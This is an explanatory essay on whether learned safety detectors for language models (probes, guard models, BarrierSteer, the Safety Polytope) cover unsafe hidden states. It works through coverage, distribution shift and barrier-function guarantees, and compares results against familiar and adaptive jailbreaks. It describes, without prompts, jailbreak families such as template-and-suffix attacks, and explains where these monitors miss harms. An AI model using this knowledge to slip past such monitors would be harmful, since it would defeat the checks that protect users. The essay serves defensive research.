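# Do labelled safety examples cover the unsafe states of a language model?

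## What are the unsafe set, coverage and distribution shift?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to refuse requests for dangerous help, but a jailbreak, a prompt written to make the model comply anyway, can get past that training. Developers therefore add defences that run alongside the model. Some of these learn from labelled examples which states of the model's internal computation go with harmful output. When they detect such a state, they block the answer or steer the model away from harmful output.

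Labelled safety examples can only come from harms that somebody thought of, collected and labelled. The states that matter are the ones a model reaches when people use it, and these may include harms that nobody has labelled.

### Hidden states and probes

To produce the next token, a language model passes the text through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state or activation, for each token. In the four models studied in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), this vector has between 3,584 and 5,120 entries. It depends on the token and all the text before it, so the same token can have different hidden states in different texts. For example, the question mark at the end of "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program, has a different hidden state from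 the question mark at the end of "How can I kill a person?"

A probe is a small classifier that scores hidden states, here for harm. The simplest kind computes *s*(*h*) = *w*·*h* + *b*, where *h* is the hidden state, *w* a list of weights of the same length and *b* a constant. A logistic function turns this score into a probability *p* that the state is unsafe. To train the probe, a researcher runs the language model on examples labelled safe (*y* = 0) or unsafe (*y* = 1), records the hidden states at one layer, and adjusts *w* and *b* to minimise the average of −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]. This penalty is large when *p* is near 1 for a safe example or near 0 for an unsafe one. The trained probe separates the states it classes as safe from those it classes as unsafe with a flat boundary. Tsatsos fitted such probes on only 450 prompts, 200 of them unsafe.

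Probes need little extra computation because the model already computes its hidden states. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their better designs rivalled language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the running cost. Many of those designs put a small neural network before the final score, which allows a curved boundary. A guard model needs more computation because it is a separate language model, trained or prompted to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) propose a third option in *Barrier Steering*, which uses the learned classifier as a barrier function. This function is non-negative on the safe set and determines how to correct a hidden state that falls outside it. Here, "detector" means any of the three when used to distinguish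 safe from unsafe.

### Where the labels come from

Some labels come from people. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set for which twelve annotators sorted conversations into safe, doubtful, or one of a list of hazard categories. At least three annotators labelled each conversation. Agreement was about 74%, so people who share written guidelines still disagree about what counts as harmful. The initial list of hazards was also incomplete. Annotators could choose "Other" and describe a harm in their own words, and the team later turned these descriptions into nine more categories.

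Other labels come from a language model used as a judge. Ghosh and colleagues needed a separate label for each response, since a conversation can count as unsafe because of the user's request even if the model refused it. When the human vote was "unsafe", they used votes from three language models to label whether the response itself was harmful.

Such judges make systematic errors. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found them better at spotting explicit harm such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels on the outputs of models under attack, and on average the judges did only slightly better than chance. The sample was hard because it contained only outputs that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the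 easy refusals. Still, a probe trained on a judge's labels learns to repeat the judge's mistakes. Its training data may include bad financial advice labelled "safe", which is arguably worse than having no examples of such advice.

Conversation labels also have to be converted into labels for hidden states. Tran and colleagues give every token of a response the label of the whole response, so an unsafe answer of 300 tokens yields 300 "unsafe" hidden states, including those of a harmless opening sentence. The probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's jailbreak defences, likewise learn from one label per exchange but score each token as it appears. The method smooths these scores over consecutive tokens so that one odd token doesn't trigger a block.

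### The true and the learned unsafe set

Let *U*, the true unsafe set, be all states that lead to harmful output or action under the intended definition of harm, whether or not anyone has labelled an example of them. A detector classifies a state as unsafe if its score exceeds a threshold *τ*. These states form the learned unsafe set, *L*, and the rest form the learned safe set. States in *L* but outside *U* produce false alarms. The uncovered region consists of states in *U* but outside *L*, which lead to harm without the detector raising an alarm.

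Nobody can inspect *U* directly, so a detector's designer can compute only with *L*. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, draw the same distinction for jailbreak experiments. They separate an "oracle" criterion, which correctly determines whether a response is harmful, from the judge available to the experimenter. Experimenters want conclusions that hold under the oracle, but they can collect verdicts only from the judge.

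### Coverage and the distribution of use

Coverage is the share of truly unsafe states that the learned unsafe set contains:

coverage = P(*h* ∈ *L* | *h* ∈ *U*).

The probability P depends on a distribution of use, which is a particular mix of users, languages, tasks and attackers. If *U* divides into kinds of harm, coverage is the average of the detection rates for each kind, weighted by how often that kind occurs among the unsafe cases. Coverage can therefore change when these weights change, even if the detector stays the same.

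To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose a detector misses 1% of violent threats, 2% of requests for malware and 60% of harmful financial advice, but its developers tested it only on threats and malware requests.

| Kind of harm | Miss rate | Share of unsafe cases in the test | Share of unsafe cases in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Malware | 2% | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Financial advice | 60% | 0 | 0.3 |
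| **All unsafe cases** | | **1.4% missed** | **19% missed** |

In the test, the detector misses 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 2% = 1.4%, so its coverage is 98.6%. In use, it misses 0.4 × 1% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.3 × 60% = 19%, so its coverage is 81%. Both figures are correct because coverage depends on the distribution it is measured on, and a coverage figure is ambiguous if that distribution isn't given. If financial advice made up only 1% of unsafe use, with threats and malware in the same ratio as in the test, the detector would miss about 2%.

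Distribution shift is a difference between the data a detector learned from and the data it is used on. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets for studying such shifts, separates subpopulation shift, where the same groups appear in different proportions, from domain generalisation, where the test groups are absent from training. The example contains both, but the change in the balance between threats and malware would by itself raise the miss rate only from 1.4% to 1.43%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the kind of harm that the test left out. An average can also hide poor coverage of one group, since coverage can be 81% overall and only 40% for financial advice. *WILDS* therefore typically scores a model by its worst group.

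### Recall, false alarms and the threshold

Several measures recur in experiments on detectors. Recall is the share of unsafe cases flagged. Coverage is the recall a detector would have if the test cases came from actual use and every label were right. The false-positive rate is the share of safe cases wrongly flagged. It has to be low because most traffic is harmless. At 5%, a service with a million safe requests a day would raise 50,000 false alarms.

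Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms, so choosing it is partly a matter of policy. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of errors in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missed attacks. Different weights would have given a different learned unsafe set from the same probe.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random unsafe case above a random safe one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. It doesn't measure how many attacks a detector catches at a false alarm rate its operator can accept. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested a detector named MTK, which compares a prompt's hidden states with those of 1,600 stored reference prompts, half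 benign and half malicious. Against SAA, a jailbreak family that adds a template and a suffix to the harmful request, MTK reached an AUROC of 0.918 on the model Llama-3. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught 0.2% of the attacks, because almost all of them scored below the threshold even though they generally scored higher than most safe prompts.

Attack success rate, the share of attempts to elicit harmful output that succeed, measures the whole system, including the model's own refusals. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that it is also an estimate that depends on which harmful requests the experimenter samples, what counts as success and who judges it. It depends on the number of attempts too, because evaluators commonly count an attack as successful if a judge flags any one of its outputs. An attack that makes thousands of attempts therefore has more chances to be counted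 as successful by mistake. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for the judge's errors.

A threshold set on old data can raise too many false alarms or miss too many unsafe prompts when the data changes. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds so that 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of harmless instructions, would raise an alarm. The detector MTK then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat, depending on the language model. Resetting the threshold on real traffic brought false alarms back to about 5%, but average recall over twelve jailbreak families on Llama-2 fell from 96.5% to 57%. The earlier recall had depended on a false-alarm rate above the intended 5%.

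Tsatsos found a similar problem with unsafe prompts. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the probes' training set, caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench, because the probes gave those prompts lower scores. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but aren't. The OR-Bench labels come from automated moderation, so labelling errors may explain some of the drop, though it seems too large for that to be the only cause.

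### Coverage by data and coverage by the detector

"Coverage" can also describe a dataset. Coverage by data means that labelled examples exist near a given state, while coverage by the detector, the quantity defined above, depends on whether the trained detector flags that state. In *Representation Bias in Data*, Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2022) survey coverage by data as a property of the dataset, regardless of what is later trained on it. They point out that random sampling does not guarantee it: if pregnant people make up 5% of a medical study's population, a perfectly drawn sample still contains few of them.

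A detector can work where it has no examples, though less well. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the AUROC was 0.996. When he held out each dataset in turn and tested on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912, which is still well above chance. Part of the reason for the drop is that hidden states contain information about a prompt's source, and a classifier could use them to identify the dataset with 96.6% accuracy. If every prompt in a dataset is malicious, a probe can label them correctly by recognising the dataset's format, but this doesn't help on prompts from a new source.

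Labelled examples similar to an attack do not guarantee its detection, and adding them can shift the decision boundary elsewhere. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with prompts built like SAA attacks. On Llama-3, recall on SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall on the other eleven jailbreak families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered recall on SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and on the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

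### The shifts a detector meets

Several kinds of distribution shift matter for language models. Developers often train detectors on conversations written by another language model, but real users phrase things differently. Training examples tend to be short chats, whereas a deployed model may read documents of hundreds of thousands of tokens or work as an agent, calling tools over many steps. People also write in languages that are missing from the labelled safety examples. New harms appear that are not yet on any list of hazards, and attackers invent jailbreak styles that are not in any training set.

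Kramár and colleagues deliberately built several of these differences into their experiment. Their training, validation and test sets shared no prompts. They trained most of their probes only on short inputs, but the tests included jailbreaks withheld from training and harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. They reported false alarms and missed attacks separately for each type of input, so readers can recompute the overall miss rate for a different mix of uses.

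## What does an invariance guarantee promise if the unsafe set was learned from examples?

Probes and guard models classify a state and leave the operator to decide what to do about it. A barrier method also corrects the state, and its designers can prove that a state that starts in the safe set stays there, a property called forward invariance. Control engineers developed the mathematics for machines such as cars, quadrotors and walking robots. An engineer who wants a robot to stop before a wall knows where the wall is. For a language model, the safe set comes from a classifier trained on labelled examples, so the theorem rules out harm only to the extent that the classifier identifies harmful states correctly.

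### Control barrier functions

Suppose that a system's state *h* changes over time, partly in response to a control input *u*. The engineer picks a smooth function *b* and defines the safe set as

*C* = {*h* : *b*(*h*) ≥ 0}.

The function is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the robot, *b* could be the distance to the wall in metres. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the central result to Nagumo, who showed in the 1940s that such a set is forward invariant exactly when *b* is not falling at any point of the boundary. A path out of *C* would have to cross the boundary with *b* falling, which this condition rules out.

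A controller that reacted only at the boundary would have to stop the robot dead. The modern condition therefore limits the rate of change everywhere:

d*b*/d*t* ≥ −*α* *b*(*h*), with *α* > 0.

With *α* = 0.5 per second, a robot 10 metres from the wall may approach it at up to 5 metres per second. At 2 metres the limit is 1 metre per second, and at the wall it is zero. Any path that obeys the condition satisfies *b*(*t*) ≥ *b*(0)e<sup>−*αt*</sup>, which is never negative if the path starts in the set. Outside the set *b* is negative, so the condition requires *b* to rise. Ames and colleagues stress that this matters in practice because noise and modelling errors can push a real system out of the set, and the same controller then drives it back.

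The function *b* is a control barrier function if, at every state, some available input satisfies the condition. Usually many inputs do, and the standard controller uses the one closest to the input the system would otherwise have used. Finding that input means solving a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance subject to linear constraints.

Harm enters this mathematics only through the engineer's choice of *b*. In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016), the invariant set *C* can be read as an under-approximation of the safe set, which means it contains no unsafe states but may leave out some safe ones. Staying in *C* guarantees safety only if *C* lies entirely within the safe set.

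### How BarrierSteer learns its barrier

BarrierSteer, the method of Tran and colleagues, replaces the engineer's function with trained classifiers. For their main experiment, they took 320 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and attacked each model with nine jailbreak methods. An automatic classifier labelled every response, and each token's hidden state at layer 20 received the label of its response. For Llama-2-7B, this produced about 2.75 million training states, roughly 100,000 of them unsafe. The data are less varied than these counts suggest, because they come from only 320 harmful behaviours and the tokens of one response share a request, a topic and a label.

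The barrier consists of several small neural networks *b*₁, …, *b*<sub>K</sub>, four by default, each of which turns a hidden state into one number. A state counts as safe if all the numbers are at least 0. The training loss has two parts:

*J*<sub>safe</sub> = Σ<sub>safe *h*</sub> Σ<sub>*k*</sub> max(0, −*b*<sub>*k*</sub>(*h*))

*J*<sub>unsafe</sub> = Σ<sub>unsafe *h*</sub> max(0, min<sub>*k*</sub> *b*<sub>*k*</sub>(*h*) + *ε*)

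Training minimises *J*<sub>safe</sub> + *λJ*<sub>unsafe</sub>, where *λ* sets the relative penalty for missing an unsafe state. A state labelled safe adds nothing to the loss if every network gives it a value of at least 0. A state labelled unsafe adds nothing if at least one network gives it −*ε* or less, where *ε* is a small margin. This is a hinge loss, meaning that it is flat up to a point and then rises in a straight line.

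Both sums run over labelled states only. A hidden state far from all of them has no term in the loss, so its barrier value depends on how the networks extrapolate. They may extrapolate well, but the training procedure doesn't require it.

### How BarrierSteer corrects a state

While the model writes, BarrierSteer evaluates the barriers on the hidden state *h*<sub>*t*</sub> of each new token. If every value is at least 0, it changes nothing. Otherwise it looks at the step the model has just taken, *h*<sub>*t*</sub> − *h*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, and finds the closest step *u* that obeys the barrier condition:

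minimise ‖*u* − (*h*<sub>*t*</sub> − *h*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)‖² subject to ∇*b*<sub>*k*</sub>(*h*<sub>*t*</sub>)·*u* + *α* *b*<sub>*k*</sub>(*h*<sub>*t*</sub>) ≥ 0 for every *k*.

Here ∇*b*<sub>*k*</sub> is the gradient, the direction in which *b*<sub>*k*</sub> rises fastest. The method then replaces *h*<sub>*t*</sub> with *h*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *u*, and the model's later layers compute the next token from the replacement.

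Solving this program with several constraints took about 34 milliseconds per corrected token in the tests of Tran and colleagues. They reduced this to 2.4 milliseconds by merging the barriers into one smooth function,

*B*(*h*) = −(1/*κ*) ln Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp(−*κ* *b*<sub>*k*</sub>(*h*)).

With a single constraint, the program has an explicit solution, which adds a multiple of the gradient of *B* to the hidden state. *B* never exceeds the smallest *b*<sub>*k*</sub>, so *B*(*h*) ≥ 0 implies that every barrier is non-negative. This condition is somewhat stricter than necessary, because *B* can be as much as (ln *K*)/*κ* below the smallest barrier. For four barriers and *κ* = 100, the values used on HarmBench, the gap is at most 0.014.

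The gap is much larger in a second experiment, which merged 14 barriers, one per category of harm, with *κ* = 0.01. It can reach 264, so if all 14 barriers were equal, each would have to be at least 264 for *B* to be non-negative. The set where *B* ≥ 0 is therefore far smaller than the set of states that all 14 classifiers accept. The algorithm still corrects a state only when an individual barrier is negative, so the set in the theorem differs a good deal from the set of states that the algorithm leaves unchanged.

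### The Safety Polytope

An earlier method, the Safety Polytope, has the same structure but with flat boundaries. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) first turn the hidden state into a list of features *f*, using a small encoder made of a linear layer with negative outputs set to zero. The safe set is a polytope, the region where *f* satisfies several linear inequalities *φ*<sub>*k*</sub>·*f* ≤ *ξ*<sub>*k*</sub>, each of which defines one flat face. Training again uses a hinge loss on states labelled safe and unsafe, here taken at the last token of each example.

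If a new hidden state falls outside the polytope, the method projects it onto the learned safe set. This means finding the nearest hidden state that satisfies all the inequalities, with distance measured as the sum of the absolute changes. Chen and colleagues solve this only approximately, with a few steps of gradient descent, so the correction does not guarantee even that the state is in the learned set.

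The theory that motivated the polytope provides the containment that classical barrier theory needs. It goes back to work by Lindner and colleagues (2024) on learning constraints from safe demonstrations. If every true constraint is linear and several behaviours satisfy them all, any weighted average of those behaviours satisfies them too. The set of such averages therefore contains nothing unsafe, even if nobody has labelled a harmful example. But computing the set's faces is infeasible for hidden states, because the standard algorithm takes time that grows like *N*<sup>*d*/2</sup> for *N* examples in *d* dimensions, and the smallest model Tran and colleagues used has *d* = 1,536. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier instead, which made the method practical, but the classifier's polytope can contain unsafe states.

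### What Theorem 1 proves

BarrierSteer's main theoretical result, Theorem 1, concerns the set *C*<sub>B</sub> = {*h* : *B*(*h*) ≥ 0}. It assumes that the barriers are continuously differentiable, which holds because the networks use smooth activation functions, and that the step *u* alone approximates the hidden state's movement over one token well. Under these assumptions, the corrected step satisfies the barrier condition for *B*. If the state is in *C*<sub>B</sub>, the condition keeps it there under the local model. If it is outside, the violation −*B* shrinks to at most e<sup>−*α*</sup> times its previous value.

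That factor can be close to 1. For the model Qwen2-1.5B, the main results use *α* = 0.01, and e<sup>−0.01</sup> is about 0.99. The theorem then guarantees only a 1% reduction in the violation per step, and at that rate halving it would take about 69 steps. Tran and colleagues say that one step may not bring the state into the safe set. The corrections worked much better in their tests than this bound requires, so the theorem doesn't explain most of the method's success.

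The second assumption also makes the theorem easier to satisfy than its counterpart in robotics. A car has momentum and weak brakes, so many functions *b* fail to be control barrier functions for it because in some states no available input would slow the car enough. BarrierSteer can overwrite the hidden state directly, so its mathematical model contains only the controller's own step. Any smooth function then qualifies if its gradient is nonzero wherever the function is negative. A classifier trained on randomly shuffled labels could satisfy the theorem as well as one trained on correct labels. The proof shows that the correction satisfies the constraint defined by the learned function, but whether that function has anything to do with harm has to be tested empirically.

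### Paths into the uncovered region

The learned safe set *C* includes the uncovered region, so a path can start at a harmless state, enter that region and remain there without leaving *C*. Such a path is consistent with forward invariance, which requires the state to stay in *C* but does not restrict where it goes within *C*.

For example, suppose a hidden state has two entries, *h* = (*h*₁, *h*₂), and the learned barrier is *b*(*h*) = 1 − *h*₁, so the learned safe set is every state with *h*₁ ≤ 1. Suppose also that all states with *h*₁ > 1 are unsafe, but the labelled examples don't include a second harm, which occurs where *h*₁ is between 0.5 and 1 and *h*₂ is at least 1.5. For a state that moves in steps, the barrier condition becomes *b*(next) ≥ (1 − *α*)*b*(now). The path below satisfies this condition with *α* = 0.5.

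| Step | Hidden state | Barrier value | Lowest value allowed next | Truly safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 1.0) | 0.8 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 2 | (0.6, 1.6) | 0.4 | 0.2 | No |
| 3 | (0.7, 1.8) | 0.3 | 0.15 | No |

BarrierSteer would not intervene at any of these steps, since the barrier is positive throughout.

A correction can also move a state into the uncovered region. Suppose the model reaches (1.4, 1.7), where *b* = −0.4 and the detector raises an alarm. Only *h*₁ has to change, so the nearest allowed point is (1, 1.7). A projection like the Safety Polytope's puts the state at that point, which is inside the uncovered region.

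BarrierSteer's own update gives a similar result. Let the previous state be (0.8, 1.3), which is truly safe, so the model's step was (0.6, 0.4). With *α* = 0.01, the barrier condition requires the first entry of the step to be at most −0.004. The closest such step is (−0.004, 0.4), which leads to (0.796, 1.7), again in the uncovered region. With *α* = 1, the update would have reached (0.4, 1.7), which is outside the region. This would have been luck, because the barrier contains no information about *h*₂ or the boundary at 0.5.

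Blocking the answer at (1.4, 1.7) would have prevented the harm, but the steering system continues the answer from a state that its detector accepts. The example shows only that the theorem allows this. How often it happens in a real model depends on where the uncovered region lies. Steering could also make an answer less harmful without reaching a truly safe state.

### Would a safety margin help?

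One natural fix is to keep the state some distance inside the boundary. Singh, Singh and colleagues do this in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) for a mathematical model of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They define *b* as a toxicity threshold minus a classifier's toxicity score, and require *b* to stay above a margin *ε* rather than above 0. Their controller uses a penalty such as ln(*b*/(*b* − *ε*)), which grows without limit as *b* falls towards *ε*.

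They also work out when a margin protects against an error in the classifier. Their mathematics requires a smooth classifier, so a developer may have to replace the original with a smooth substitute. If the two classifiers' scores never differ by more than *η*, and the controller keeps the substitute's margin above *η*, the original classifier's score also meets its threshold.

The same argument would cover errors about harm itself if somebody could bound them. In the two-dimensional example, a margin slightly above 0.5 would exclude the whole uncovered region, while a margin of 0.2 would still admit states with *h*₁ between 0.5 and 0.8. If the missed harm were at *h*₁ = −3, the margin would have to exceed 4, and the controller would exclude most of the harmless states too. Margins help with unsafe states that the classifier places near its boundary, but an unlabelled kind of harm can lie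 far from the boundary, where the classifier may score it as confidently safe. Singh and colleagues claim guarantees only for the idealised model and the classifier's score, not for the behaviour of a deployed language model.

### What a transferable guarantee needs

Robotics has a related problem. A camera image has too many pixels for most verification methods, so engineers compress it into a short vector, called a latent, and control the robot in the space of latents. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, studied when a guarantee about the latent also holds for the real system. Write *x* for the real state, *E*(*x*) for its latent, and *S*<sub>*x*</sub> for the set of real states that are safe. They define the latent safe set as

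*S*<sub>*z*</sub> = (*E*(*S*<sub>*x*</sub><sup>c</sup>))<sup>c</sup>,

where the superscript c means "everything outside". Read from the inside out, the formula takes all unsafe real states, finds the latents they map to, and keeps only the latents that are left. A latent is therefore safe only if no unsafe real state maps to it. One unsafe state is enough to rule out a latent, however many safe states share it.

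The guarantee transfers if the set certified by the barrier still lies inside *S*<sub>*z*</sub> after it is enlarged to include every latent with a barrier value of at least −*Gγ*/*α*. Here *γ* is the largest error in the predicted motion of the latent, *G* is a bound on how steeply the barrier changes, and *α* is the rate from the barrier condition. If the enlarged set is also compact and not empty, the corresponding real states form a forward-invariant set that contains only safe states.

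For a language model, the hidden state at layer 20 serves as the latent. The real state is everything that determines the rest of the answer, including the whole text so far. A hidden state counts as truly unsafe if any unsafe real state maps to it. Under this definition, the condition of Lutkus and colleagues requires the uncovered region to be empty, with a margin around it. This is stronger than a measured coverage of 100%, because a test on sampled prompts can miss rare states.

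In one case study, two vehicles must avoid a collision. The vehicles' positions define a collision, so the engineer can compute the unsafe set and check the condition. Checking it for a language model would require a complete description of all harmful texts, and developers who had one would not need to learn the set from examples. More labels make the condition more plausible, but no finite list of labels proves it without further assumptions about the states between the labelled ones.

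### Missing labels and missing information

A barrier can be positive at an unsafe state because labels are missing, or because the hidden state lacks the information needed to tell safe from unsafe. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives an example of the second problem that closely resembles the one above. The real state has two entries, *x*₁ and *x*₂, but the latent keeps only *x*₁. The barrier is again 1 − *x*₁, while true safety is 1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂ (the paper allows any positive weight on *x*₂). The second entry grows exponentially and never affects the first.

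One path starts at (0, 0) and another at (0, 0.1), with no control applied, and *x*₂ grows exponentially at a rate of 1 per unit of time. The latent stays at 0 on both paths, so the barrier stays at 1. True safety also stays at 1 on the first path, but on the second it is 1 − 0.1e<sup>*t*</sup>, which falls below zero after about 2.3 units of time. The barrier satisfies its condition exactly and the model of the latent has no error, yet no function of the latent's history can distinguish the two paths.

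Labels would not help here, although they would in the earlier example. The hidden state there contained *h*₂, but the classifier did not use it because no labelled harm depended on *h*₂. Training on labelled examples near (0.7, 1.7) could have given the classifier a better boundary.

The positive result of Mootz and colleagues makes the two requirements explicit. True safety never falls below −(*Gγ*/*α* + *D*), where *D* is the largest drop in true safety between a chosen reference state and another reachable state with the same latent. Missing information makes *D* large, and infinite in their example. The bound also assumes that the barrier does not exceed true safety at the reference states, which the designer has to ensure. Missing labels break this assumption because the learned barrier is positive in the uncovered region, where true safety is negative.

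A robot controller trained with good labels can still fail if its inputs lack the information it needs. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and lift it before the wax overheated. They generated the labels automatically from an infrared camera's temperature measurements. A controller that received both infrared and colour images lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. One that received only colour images failed 85% of the time, because colour images contain little information about temperature.

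If a safe and an unsafe state share a latent, a filter must misclassify one of them. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) prove this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* and note that a better classifier on the same latent cannot prevent the error. A filter can still catch every unsafe state by also rejecting any safe state with the same latent, so missing information may cause false alarms rather than harm.

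Hidden states in language models can have this defect for two reasons. First, later layers also use information stored from earlier tokens, so the vector for one token at one layer is not the model's whole state. Second, models usually sample each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt, with identical hidden states, can lead to a refusal in one run and a harmful answer in another. If every token has some chance of being chosen, however small, almost any hidden state could precede harmful text, and the latent safe set, read strictly, would be empty. A workable definition has to set a probability threshold, for instance by calling a state unsafe if the chance of a harmful continuation is more than one in a thousand.

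Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, avoid the loss of information by using a fuller state, which includes what every layer has stored about all earlier tokens. They set a limit on the safety cost of each answer and prove that an optimal way of choosing tokens, if one with finite cost exists, stays within the limit with probability 1. The theorem assumes a function that assigns the safety cost, and in their experiments this function is a trained model. By this measure, 91% of the answers from Alpaca-7B and all of those from Beaver-7B were safe. A harm that the cost model fails to detect is assigned no cost, so the guarantee still depends on the training examples even though the hidden state is complete. They leave jailbreaks to future work.

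### What a conditional guarantee is good for

Tran and colleagues state in their abstract that the guarantees are conditional on the barriers capturing the intended safety property. In an appendix, they ask whether BarrierSteer provides a worst-case guarantee and answer "No", because safety data are finite while the space of possible answers is enormous, and because later layers can still produce unsafe text from a hidden state that the classifier accepts. They add that the barriers may miss a harmful behaviour that is absent from the training data. They therefore do not promise safe text, although a reader who sees only the words "forward invariant" could easily think they do.

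A conditional result is still useful because it separates deciding which states are unsafe from keeping the model out of them. When a harmful answer gets through, developers can check the recorded barrier values. If the values stayed positive, either the learned safe set was too large or the hidden state lacked information, and a stronger correction would not have helped. If they were negative, the detector worked but the correction was too weak. The method also greatly reduced attack success on harmful requests held out of training.

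When developers discover a new harm, they can train another barrier on it and require states to satisfy the new barrier as well as the old ones. If they leave the old barriers unchanged, every state that was flagged before is still flagged, so the uncovered region can shrink but not grow. Adding examples to a single detector, by contrast, can make it miss states it used to flag. Tehabsim and colleagues found that new reference prompts lowered MTK's recall on other jailbreaks. However, each extra barrier can add false alarms, and developers can only train one for a harm they already know about.

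## How did learned barriers perform on harms and attacks outside their training data?

Training determines a barrier's values only near labelled states, so its behaviour elsewhere has to be tested. The main tests of BarrierSteer used harmful requests absent from its training data, while the main tests of the Safety Polytope used new attack methods. Low attack success in one kind of test therefore doesn't imply low attack success in the other.

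### New requests, familiar attacks

Tran and colleagues trained their barriers on 320 of HarmBench's 400 harmful behaviours and tested them on the other 80. The same nine attack methods produced the training and test prompts, so the test covered new requests but no new attack styles. The topics were probably familiar too, because the split did not hold out any of HarmBench's few broad categories. *A Coin Flip for Safety* lists cybercrime, harassment and misinformation among them.

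The table gives attack success rates. Results with BarrierSteer active include the standard deviation over five runs. The training data did not include the adaptive attack, which is discussed below. The last column gives results for the same attack with the steering strength *α* set to 0.01 for all models.

| Model | Familiar attacks, undefended | Familiar attacks, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, undefended | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer at *α* = 0.01 |
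|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0% | 70% | 53% ± 23 | 73% ± 1 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% ± 1.9 | 74% | 19.6% ± 2.6 | 61% ± 11 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% ± 0.5 | 62% | 24.8% ± 1.8 | 24.8% ± 1.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% ± 2.2 | 72% | 1.6% ± 0.9 | 19% ± 14 |

The success rate of familiar attacks fell to between 0% and 1.3%, which is good evidence that the barriers work on new requests within the topics they were trained on. The side effects were mostly small. Refusals of harmless prompts in XSTest rose by at most four percentage points, and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by less than two. One exception is Qwen2-1.5B's score on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, which fell from 25% to 13%. The score was just as low at a tenth of the steering strength and under several rival steering methods, so the test set-up may be responsible.

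One run was much worse than the average. Against AutoDAN, one of the nine attacks, BarrierSteer on Ministral-8B had a mean attack success rate of 6.5% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 14.5. Because success rates can't be negative, a standard deviation that large is possible only if four of the five rates were zero. One run therefore let through 32.5% of these attacks and the other four let through none. A developer who trained only one barrier could have ended up with the bad one.

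### An attack absent from training

The adaptive attack searches for a prompt that works against the model while the steering is active. BarrierSteer still lowered the attack's success rate on every model, but the reductions varied much more between models than they did for the familiar attacks.

Tran and colleagues write that they used *α* = 0.01 for their main results, but their fuller results for every strength they tried show that the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama come from *α* = 0.1. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded slightly more often on defended Gemma than on undefended Gemma, and Ministral lost most of its protection.

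Even the 53% for Gemma is weak evidence of a benefit. The drop from 70% is only 17 points, and the standard error of the mean is about 10 points, given a standard deviation of 23 over five runs. It was also the best result among seven strengths between 0.001 and 1, and the other six gave between 64% and 73%. At six of the seven strengths, success on the familiar attacks was 0%, so a barrier could block all of those attacks and still give almost no protection against this one.

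The barrier cut the adaptive attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B from 72% to 1.6%, but this model was easy to protect against that attack. Self-Reminder, a defence that only adds instructions to behave responsibly to the prompt, cut the rate to 2%, although it also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 42% to 68%. Ministral gives better evidence for the barrier because Self-Reminder had no effect there, but the barrier's good result depends on a narrow choice of strength. At *α* = 0.2, the attack succeeded only 11% of the time, but the model refused 68% of harmless prompts and its GSM8K score fell from 64% to 10%.

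The published success rates don't show whether the adaptive attack succeeded in the uncovered region or at flagged states where the correction failed, and Tran and colleagues do not report barrier values during the attacks. On Gemma, raising the correction strength from 0.01 to 1 barely helped. This fits the first explanation better, because a stronger correction has no effect at states the barrier accepts.

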